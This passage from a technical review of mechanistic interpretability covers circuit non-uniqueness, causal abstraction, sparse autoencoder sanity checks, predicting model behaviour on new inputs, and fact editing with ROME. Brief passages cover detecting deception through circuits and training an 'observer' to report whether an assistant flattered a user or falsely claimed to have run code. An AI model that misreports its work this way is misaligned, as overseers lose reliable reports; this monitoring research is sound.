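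Some of these disagreements arise because researchers are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a human-written program, so they knew exactly how it worked. It computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries useful information only about each token's position, which is the same for every text. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another text preserves that information, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) removes it, so the connection seems essential. Three automated methods for finding circuits appeared to miss part of the correct circuit when the researchers used zero ablation to define the reference circuit, but recovered it perfectly when the methods and the reference circuit used the same kind of ablation.

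An engineer therefore has to decide what the circuit should explain. In the sentence about Mary and John, replacing activations with averages tests only how the model chooses between names, while setting them to zero also tests whatever makes it produce a name at all. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling gave completely different results for the same neurons. The choice of prompts matters too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that swapping in examples with the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes methods that guarantee more stable results.

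### Many circuits can pass the same test

Even with a fixed test, more than one circuit can pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A system has one input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1. Ablating $B$ doesn't change the output, so $A$ alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, but so is $B$ alone. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, since they are the same size. Intervening on one part at a time rules out both circuits and leaves only an explanation that includes $A$ and $B$. For example, if someone sets $A$ to 0 when the input is 1, the real system still outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $A$ outputs 0.

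Real networks are harder to interpret. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for each input whether it alone is 1. The network was small enough for the researchers to test whether each possible circuit gave the right answers with everything else removed.

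They found 85 perfect circuits. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average that were consistent with the neurons' activations, which gives about 45,500 explanations in all. They also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. With two candidate algorithms, they found 159 placements in the network that passed every intervention test, including placements of both algorithms.

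As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had only one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four functions did not reduce it further. This suggests that a network has fewer alternative explanations when more of its capacity is in use. But the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

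These counts overstate the disagreement for someone who only wants to know which algorithm a network uses, because the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons counts as two explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, unless researchers require circuits to be minimal, they can create an even more trivial alternative by adding a variable that does nothing.

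Research from 2026 suggests that larger models have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports evidence of it in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examined pretrained models from three families and tested every subset of the groups of neurons that a circuit study would report. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

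*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a model can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. A model's answer depends on a sum of contributions from many components, and the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of components. Some very different subsets must therefore add up to nearly the same total. If the top answer leads by a wide enough margin, the small difference between these totals doesn't change it. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but it doesn't show how often a researcher's usual methods would find one rather than another.

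Evidence so far is mixed on whether such circuits differ in a way that matters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes earlier research in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, but its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

### When almost any algorithm fits

Researchers who start with an algorithm often rely on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on corresponding parts of the two have corresponding effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, which they are if both contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches,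 then compares the results.

In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two hidden units compare the first pair of objects, $x_1$ and $x_2$, by computing $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both units are zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't, so the units correspond to the algorithm's step "does the first pair match?" Suppose the objects in the first pair differ and those in the second match, so the answer is no. A researcher then replaces the two units' activations with those from an input whose first pair matches. According to the algorithm, the answer should change to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

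Trained networks rarely store each step of a computation in its own neurons. Researchers therefore look for a reversible map $\phi$ that transforms the activations into new variables. They swap the values of some of these variables between inputs and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back to activations. Usually $\phi$ is a linear map such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

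Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on $\phi$ the test becomes empty. Any algorithm that solves the task then matches any network that solves it, given these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for finite strings of text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
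- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations always contain enough information to identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's output after a swap and set the activations to produce it. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the map performs. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

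They also showed that a computer can learn such maps. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm for the indirect object task with one internal step, which checks the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. But a map made from an eight-layer neural network reached about 100% accuracy on models of every size whose weights were still random. These models couldn't do the task, so this accuracy can't have meant that they were using the algorithm.

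Two other results make this less discouraging. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on the largest model after it had finished training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability. The complicated map had achieved a perfect match, but its accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from those it was trained on.

### Plausible features from random networks

A randomly initialised network is a useful check on SAEs, as it was on saliency maps. SAEs supply the parts for some circuits. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described what activated each of 100 entries per SAE, then used the description to judge which marked words had really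 activated the entry. In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for random models as for trained ones.

The descriptions could still be accurate. A random network passes on information about which word it received, so an entry can reliably respond to one word without reflecting anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues did find that entries in random models were usually activated by only one or a few different tokens, while those in trained models responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The usual scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess.

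Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs recover known features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 entries each. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered almost all of the features in an easier version where every feature was equally common. Heap and colleagues mainly used TopK, so a better design doesn't by itself solve the problem with random networks.

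Korznikov and colleagues used activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B to compare ordinary SAEs with versions that had to keep some parts at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour, while the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. So an SAE can be fairly useful for editing a model without having found the features that the model uses.

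### Choosing between explanations

One response is to allow only simple maps between a network and an algorithm, such as linear ones. An argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily use information stored linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found such cases in small recurrent networks. But nobody has shown that the restriction is always right. Sutter and colleagues felt that their results favoured linear maps but could not justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, which suggests that even they can learn part of the answer. A similar rule for circuits is to prefer the smallest, but this did not single out one explanation in the XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron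 is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge explanations by what they predict. They accept Sutter's theorem and even grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map provides a way to control it, but they deny that every such match explains much. If a child who passes the test with shapes and faces really compares "same" with "different", the child should also pass with arrows that point up or down. A match that works only for the original objects doesn't help predict this. The complicated maps that failed on new names would also fail by this standard. Geiger and colleagues add that such maps are hard to find in practice, but this was true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter's team tried on the pairs task, and the other two matched almost perfectly.

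Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, also give weight to success on new data. Their example is a pair of published explanations of the same model that contradict each other, although each seemed valid. They recommend choosing explanations that are simple and hard to vary. For an explanation $E$ with complexity $k(E)$, they define the latter as a local maximum of

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

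so that any small change makes the explanation fit worse or become more complicated without fitting enough better. Someone who can rescue a circuit from every failed prediction by adding another backup head has an explanation that is easy to vary. The score depends on how one measures complexity, however, so two researchers could still rank the same explanations differently.

Several explanations may also be correct at once. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice to analyze neurons, features, circuits or larger patterns as a hypothesis, and looking for what stays the same across models and training runs. They cite evidence that an algorithm can remain fairly stable while the components that implement it change, and that separately trained SAEs can find different features within the same overall space of activations.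 On this view, two circuit explanations may describe the same procedure even if they identify different heads as the ones that copy a name.

Hu and colleagues also warn against inferring a component's role from the damage its removal causes. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately impairs its singing, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions. Ablating an attention head in a language model can similarly disrupt other components, so researchers should predict which later activations will and won't change, as well as whether the output will get worse.

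Some conflicts between explanations disappear if we accept that a network can be described at several levels, but others remain. Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level, and some of these assigned different logic gates to the same neurons. Either such explanations lead to different predictions for at least some interventions or inputs, or the difference between them has no practical importance.

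### Which uses depend on the right mechanism?

Non-uniqueness is most harmful when someone relies on a circuit for more than it has been tested on. If an engineer removes the name movers to stop GPT-2 small from copying names, the model will still copy them. Similarly, an auditor can't rule out deception just because one known "deception circuit" is inactive, since the model may produce the same behaviour in another way. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers circuits filed as evidence about a model, for instance to satisfy an auditor. Another competent analyst could make different but equally defensible choices and file a different circuit. That is a serious problem if the circuit is supposed to establish why the model refused a particular person a loan.

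Other uses don't need a unique explanation. Engineers can use a probe or steering vector they have tested on realistic cases, whatever the mechanism behind it. The accuracy proofs of Gross and colleagues hold even if a rival explanation would have led to a different proof. An incomplete circuit can also be a good source of tests. The indirect object circuit led Wang and colleagues to test prompts that repeat Mary's name, and they could count the model's mistakes without determining which heads caused them.

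## Do explanations of internals predict behaviour on new inputs?

Researchers usually test a mechanistic explanation by predicting what ablation or patching will do. Developers more often want to know how an unmodified model will respond to an untested input. The circuit for finishing a sentence led to one successful prediction of this kind, about prompts that repeat "Mary". A few researchers have tested such predictions more directly, but they disagree about whether looking inside a model helps and whether a signal has to be part of the mechanism to be useful for prediction.

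### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label sequences of round brackets as true or false. Two different rules fitted the training data. Under the counting rule, a sequence is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule adds that, reading from the left, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols. The difference between them is the depth:

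$$d(j) = o(j) - c(j)$$

For a sequence of $n$ brackets, the counting rule requires $d(n) = 0$. The nesting rule also requires $d(j) \ge 0$ at every position $j$.

The sequence `(())` is true under both rules, and `(((` is false under both. The rules disagree on `())(`. It has two brackets of each kind, so it is true under the counting rule, but its depth runs 1, 0, −1, 0, so it is false under the nesting rule. The million training sequences included none on which the rules disagree, so a model could label all of them correctly with either rule. Li and colleagues then tested every model on 1,000 sequences on which the rules do disagree.

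The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, random starting weights, order of training data and strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences, but this accuracy did not predict how they would label new ones. On new sequences, some followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a third group used only the first bracket. The models in the third group had not used this shortcut on familiar data, where it would have mislabelled half of the false sequences.

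Attention patterns did give some indication of which rule a model would follow. Li and colleagues looked at the token that marks the end of a sequence, where the model gives its answer, and measured how much attention each head paid from there to every earlier bracket. Some heads paid more attention to every position of negative depth than to any other position, or the reverse. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the sequences that contained both kinds of position. The nesting rule forbids negative depth, so they expected models with hierarchical heads to follow that rule.

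As predicted, among the models with two or three layers, those that had at least one hierarchical head on familiar data were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new data. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the rule. The attention patterns also improved predictions for people who already knew a model's number of layers and other training settings.

### A clue that is not a cause

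If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disrupting them should make a model follow it less. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all the preceding tokens. Models with heads that consistently favoured negative depths on the new sequences did then follow the rule less.

Most hierarchical heads instead favoured negative depths if the whole sequence ended at a negative depth, and the other positions if it did not. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had this type, 9% had the type that always favours negative depths, and another 8% had both. In models whose heads showed this end-dependent pattern on the new sequences, making attention uniform led the models to follow the nesting rule more closely. The pattern was a sign that a model had learned the rule, but it interfered with the model's use of the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side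 effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar data. They can't attribute the effect to particular heads, because they changed all the heads at once.

Even a correct description of a head's attention on familiar sequences did not reliably predict its attention on new ones. Of the heads that tracked depth on the familiar ones, 23% no longer did so reliably on the new sequences. All the new sequences end at depth zero, so the end-dependent heads should have favoured non-negative depths, but 25% of them became detectors of negative depth. Predictions about individual heads were therefore less robust than the prediction about the whole model.

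Ablation on familiar data could also have misled the engineer into thinking that the attention patterns hardly matter. Replacing them with uniform attention lowered accuracy on that data by only 0.5% on average, but it had large effects on the new sequences. The effects on familiar and new data were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues think that a model may have backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. An ablation that does no harm on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

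Li and colleagues draw an instrumentalist conclusion from these results. Instrumentalists in the philosophy of science think a theory should predict observations, whether or not the objects it mentions are real. Li and colleagues treat hierarchical structure as a useful part of a predictive account, without insisting that they have found a true hierarchical mechanism. They compare their method to twin studies, from which geneticists can learn a lot without editing a gene. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, had already challenged the view that only causal interventions can explain a model's behaviour.

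The experiment shows that a non-causal clue can predict behaviour, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew both candidate rules, and they could confirm the link between attention and behaviour because they had tested 270 models on the new data. A company with one large model couldn't confirm the link this way. Anyone who has thought of sequences like `())(` can also find out which rule a model follows by running it on a few of them. The attention patterns would be most useful to someone who hadn't thought of these sequences, but that person might not have thought to look for depth either.

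### When a simplified model stops matching

People could also try to predict a model's behaviour by building a simpler version they can follow and watching what it does. Friedman and colleagues (2023) had warned about this approach in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on brackets and on computer code, then simplified the models' internal representations, for example by keeping only the few directions along which the activations vary most.

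The simplified versions matched the original models well on familiar data, but less well on brackets in new arrangements, deeper nesting and code in other programming languages. In some tests, the original model handled the new data but the simplified version failed. In another, the simplified version did better than the original, so an auditor relying on it would have missed real failures, which is worse than expecting failures that never happen.

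The laptop recommender shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose its activation along one direction is zero for the first four items in a list and grows with each item after that. The shop's lists all have four laptops, so this activation is always zero, and a simplified model without that direction gives the same recommendations as the original. On a list of nine holiday flats, the two models may give different recommendations. Testing more lists of four laptops would not reveal this difference, but it would make the engineers more confident in the simplified model.

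The same can happen with a circuit or an SAE, since both leave something out. If researchers decide what to leave out by checking that nothing changes on their own data, they may discard something that affects the model's behaviour on other data.

### Checking an answer against a known mechanism

Researchers can also use a mechanism more narrowly, to judge whether the model has answered a question correctly. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, assume that a model that solves a task systematically will probably keep getting it right as long as it uses the same mechanism. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tasks for which other researchers had already proposed a mechanism.

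In one task, the model has to name the country that a city is in. The proposed mechanism has one intermediate step, in which the model represents the country before writing it down. Counterfactual simulation checks whether this step still works:

1. The researchers find the directions in the activations that represent the country. They take pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly and swap candidate directions between them. They adjust the choice until the swap changes the answer to the other prompt's country as reliably as possible.
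2. They run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and record its answer. Suppose the prompt has its labels in Japanese and asks about Lyon, and the model answers "France".
3. They take the part of the activation that should represent the country and patch it into a familiar prompt about another city, such as Toronto. The rest of the familiar prompt's activation stays as it was.
4. They see whether the model now answers "France" to the question about Toronto.
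5. They repeat this with several familiar prompts and average the results.

If the rows of a matrix $Q$ are the directions from the first step, the patched activation is

$$h' = (I - Q^\top Q)\,h_{\text{familiar}} + Q^\top Q\,h_{\text{new}}$$

The second term carries over the country from the new prompt, and the first term keeps everything else from the familiar one. Averaging over many familiar prompts estimates how strongly the answer $Y$ depends on the country variable $V$ whatever the background $B$ happens to be:

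$$P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\,[P(Y \mid V, B)]$$

A high score means that the model represented France in its usual way and that this was enough to produce the answer. If the score is low, "France" may have come from something else in the prompt, so the researchers predict an error. They can make this prediction without knowing which country Lyon is in.

Value probing uses the same directions but takes less computation, because it doesn't require patching each new prompt's activation into many others. The researchers train a linear classifier to recognise which country the part of the activation along these directions represents, using prompts that the model answered correctly. On a new prompt, the score is the classifier's probability for the most likely country. An activation that lies between the regions for France and Belgium gets a low score, so the researchers again predict an error.

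Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that don't use the mechanism. One is a confidence score based on the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other is a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the last token of the prompt. Researchers often choose this position out of habit, without checking whether the activation there affects the answer.

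The measure of success was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUROC on familiar prompts, then after a change that should not affect how to solve the task. Where a method had several versions, it shows the best score.

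| Task and change | Confidence score | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency symbol | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Which name is not repeated? Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? Both worked examples from Suriname | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
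| Multiple-choice exam. An extra, distracting option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Obeying an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter. Rephrased prompt | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

The ordinary probe beat counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks with familiar prompts, but lost to it on all five after the prompts were changed. Across ten such changes, counterfactual simulation came first in eight and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was less consistent, scoring 0.777 with a new currency symbol but only 0.611 with Chinese names.

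Examining the causal variable explains only part of this advantage. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on that variable, its score rose from 0.607 to 0.806 on Chinese names, but only from 0.627 to 0.693 on the new currency. Counterfactual simulation did better on both by testing whether the variable still had its usual effect.

The benefit also grew with the difficulty of the new prompts. When the worked examples in the city task came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely fell, from 90% to 89%. The best confidence score did as well as counterfactual simulation, at about 0.93, so a comparison on this nearly familiar data alone would have shown no advantage to using the mechanism. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score dropped to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

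Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires someone to propose a mechanism first. For the exam, which covers 57 subjects, they knew how the model handles the multiple-choice format but not how it answers a question about abstract algebra, and on familiar questions the method did no better than the confidence score. The method also works only after the model has processed the new prompt, so it can flag an untrustworthy answer for a user but can't help a developer identify beforehand which prompts will cause trouble. The comparison didn't include a second language model that reads the question and checks the answer, which would be hard to beat on questions as easy as which country Lyon is in.

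### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

Karvonen and colleagues did use a strong baseline of this kind when they tested interpretability tools with CHIVE, their system for explaining odd behaviour by editing prompts. They ran it on Gemma-3-27B with 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An AI judge scored how well the experiments supported each proposed cause. The researchers then turned individual experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They removed claims that had vague causes, effects that did not recur, or edits that changed several things at once, leaving 1,294.

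A predictor agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it had nothing else to go on. In the other conditions it could also consult one tool up to five times per claim:

- With an activation oracle, it could ask a question about the activations from any stretch of the transcript.
- With an NLA, it could choose up to 32 tokens at a time and receive a description of the activation at each.
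- With an SAE, it could choose up to 32 tokens at a time and receive the labels of the 15 most active entries at each.

The agent was not allowed to edit the prompt or change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The researchers repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors. These are the AUROC scores:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
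|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. Changing the number of tool calls and tokens made no real difference for Opus. The tools also didn't help when the model under study was Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 adjust each tool's prompts and settings overnight, but that didn't help either.

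The predictors did use the tools. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that a chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions did not mention MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. When the prompt was edited this way, Gemma's recommendation indeed stayed the same.

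In another case the NLA made the prediction worse. A user asked what goals streamers on the website Twitch set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor lowered its probability that changing the default setting would affect the behaviour, from 0.56 to 0.32. In fact, the change eliminated the behaviour.

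Gains and losses like these nearly cancelled out. With the NLA, the predictor predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools didn't help because their outputs name features but seldom state causes. The outputs almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but a reader could usually see both in the transcript. An AI judge found that the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 effective edits (0.6%). Describing every token in the transcript raised this only to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones, but adding them to the predictions from the transcript improved the AUROC by just 0.001.

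In another example from the same research, similar to the laptop bias, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show came first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last. Its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. Even if an activation reading mentioned both the show and the start of the list, a predictor would still have to guess whether the position affected the choice.

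The researchers acknowledge that doing well on the test would have no practical use in itself, because anyone who can run the model can find out what an edit does. The test stands in for questions that are harder to check, where they still expect the tools to be most valuable. They also note that all the behaviours had a cause that someone could isolate by editing the prompt, and that most were simpler than those developers worry about. Some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit, so nobody knows how much better than 0.81 a predictor could do. The tools also read only activations, and the missing causal relationships might be visible in weights or circuits. The researchers' post about the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, advises treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive evidence at most.

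### Why the results differ

Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role were the most reliable, while Li and colleagues predicted a model's rule from attention patterns that sometimes pushed the model away from that rule. These results are compatible, because a correlation is good enough for prediction if it persists under the new conditions. A barometer can predict storms at sea level but mislead a climber, because air pressure also falls with height. Li and colleagues checked that their correlation persisted across many models on the new sequences. The probes that Huang and colleagues tested were trained only on familiar prompts given to one model, and much of what they had picked up did not carry over.

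A causal relationship is more likely to persist, but this isn't guaranteed. Ablation had little effect on familiar brackets and a large effect on new ones, and some heads changed roles. Predicting behaviour on new inputs therefore takes evidence that the relationship is not only causal but also stable, as Woodward requires of a good causal explanation. Counterfactual simulation provides some of this evidence because it retests the mechanism on each new prompt.

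The negative result from CHIVE is also compatible with the positive one from Huang and colleagues. Counterfactual simulation uses patching and starts from a tested account of how the model does one task. The predictors in CHIVE faced hundreds of different behaviours, received internal readouts instead of mechanistic explanations, and were not allowed to intervene. The null result is therefore strong evidence against relying on such readouts to identify causes, but it provides little evidence about how useful a correct circuit could be.

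The baselines also differed. In CHIVE, a tool had to add to what a very capable language model could work out from the transcript. The attention patterns only had to add to what a model's training settings predicted, and counterfactual simulation only had to beat confidence scores and probes. Neither positive study shows that people with a mechanistic explanation predict better than people who carefully study only the model's behaviour.

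### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues got better results when they used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own transcripts, described an edit to the prompt, and trained it to answer yes or no when asked if the edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

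Both models became much better at predicting the results of experiments they had not seen, including experiments on conversations from a different source. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's, which read the same transcripts without special training. When the researchers put back the claims they had filtered out, the trained models scored slightly higher than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033. Their advantage was greatest for behaviours with vague causes.

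The training also helped with a kind of question it had not included. Users described a personal conflict and added their own opinion about who was in the wrong, and the model had to say whether it would have given a different verdict without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes every time. Afterwards it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of those where it had not. For Opus, the figures were 67% and 12%. After training, the larger Qwen model still said yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

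A model might predict itself well because it has privileged access, meaning information about its own internal state that an outsider lacks, or because it has learned how it tends to behave, as an outsider could. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, and then training both on the same data about Llama. The model predicting itself did no better than the other in either case. The simplest interpretation is that the training taught the models which edits matter to which behaviours, and that their own internals gave them no detectable advantage. Karvonen and colleagues note that privileged access might still appear with more data, since other researchers have found it in the narrower task of judging a hint's influence.

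Training models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the results of prompt edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Such explanations could also mislead people, who might have no quick way to check them.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports evidence that privileged access exists. It gives Qwen3.6-27B a separate role, the observer, which uses the same weights as the assistant but answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. One stage of the training uses prompt edits generated with CHIVE's procedure. The main tests covered what the assistant had done, such as whether it had changed its answer to please a user or falsely claimed to have run code. The observer reached an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for another model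 that read the transcripts and 0.796 for an activation oracle.

Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer benefited from sharing the assistant's weights. However, both scored lower than the transcript reader, which was not trained on these data, so they may have been poor monitors for other reasons. Karvonen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using each of their two models once as the insider and once as the outsider, but they asked about the effects of prompt edits. A model may have useful private information about whether it has just misled someone but not about which words in the prompt made it do so.

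## Do they give better control than prompting and fine-tuning?

A developer can change a model's behaviour by prompting it or fine-tuning it on examples, and neither requires knowledge of its internals. Interpretability researchers hope to do better by changing only the parts responsible for a behaviour. Orgad and colleagues count such targeted repairs among the most actionable things the field could produce, though they describe them as not yet fully practical. A repair is worthwhile only if it changes the behaviour more effectively than prompting or fine-tuning, causes less damage elsewhere, or works where they fail.

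### Finding a fact and changing it

Facts are a good test of whether knowing where a model stores something helps people change it. If a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", something in its weights must connect the Space Needle to Seattle. An engineer who knew where that connection was could presumably rewrite it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues presented causal tracing, a method for locating such connections, and ROME (rank-one model editing), a method for rewriting them.

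Causal tracing uses three runs of the model:

1. The researchers run the prompt normally, record the activations and note the probability of "Seattle". In one example it was 0.923.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" and run the prompt again. The probability fell to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but at one token and a few neighbouring layers they patch in the activations from the first run.

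The tracing effect is how much the third run raises the probability of "Seattle" above 0.001. A large effect means the patched activations carry the fact. Meng and colleagues found that the average effect was large in the early and middle layers of neurons, at the last token of the subject's name.

ROME treats one of the weight matrices in such a layer, $W$, as a memory. A vector $k_*$ that represents the subject serves as a key, and multiplying it by $W$ retrieves a value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Portland, the engineer computes a value $v_*$ that leads to the answer "Portland" and changes the matrix:

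$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other memories. $W'$ maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. For any other key, the edit adds the same vector $\Lambda$, scaled by how closely that key matches $k_*$. A good edit must also apply to paraphrases but not to similar subjects. After an edit that moves Paris to Italy, the model should give the new answer when asked where Paris "is situated", but still place Marseille in France.

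ROME's edits at layer 6 of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the probability of the new answer. Causal tracing had guided the choice of layer, so it looked as if the engineers knew where to edit because they knew where facts were located.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that many seemed to lie outside the layers that people usually edit. They then edited every fact at several layers. If location matters, edits should succeed more often at layers where the fact has a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success,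 and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

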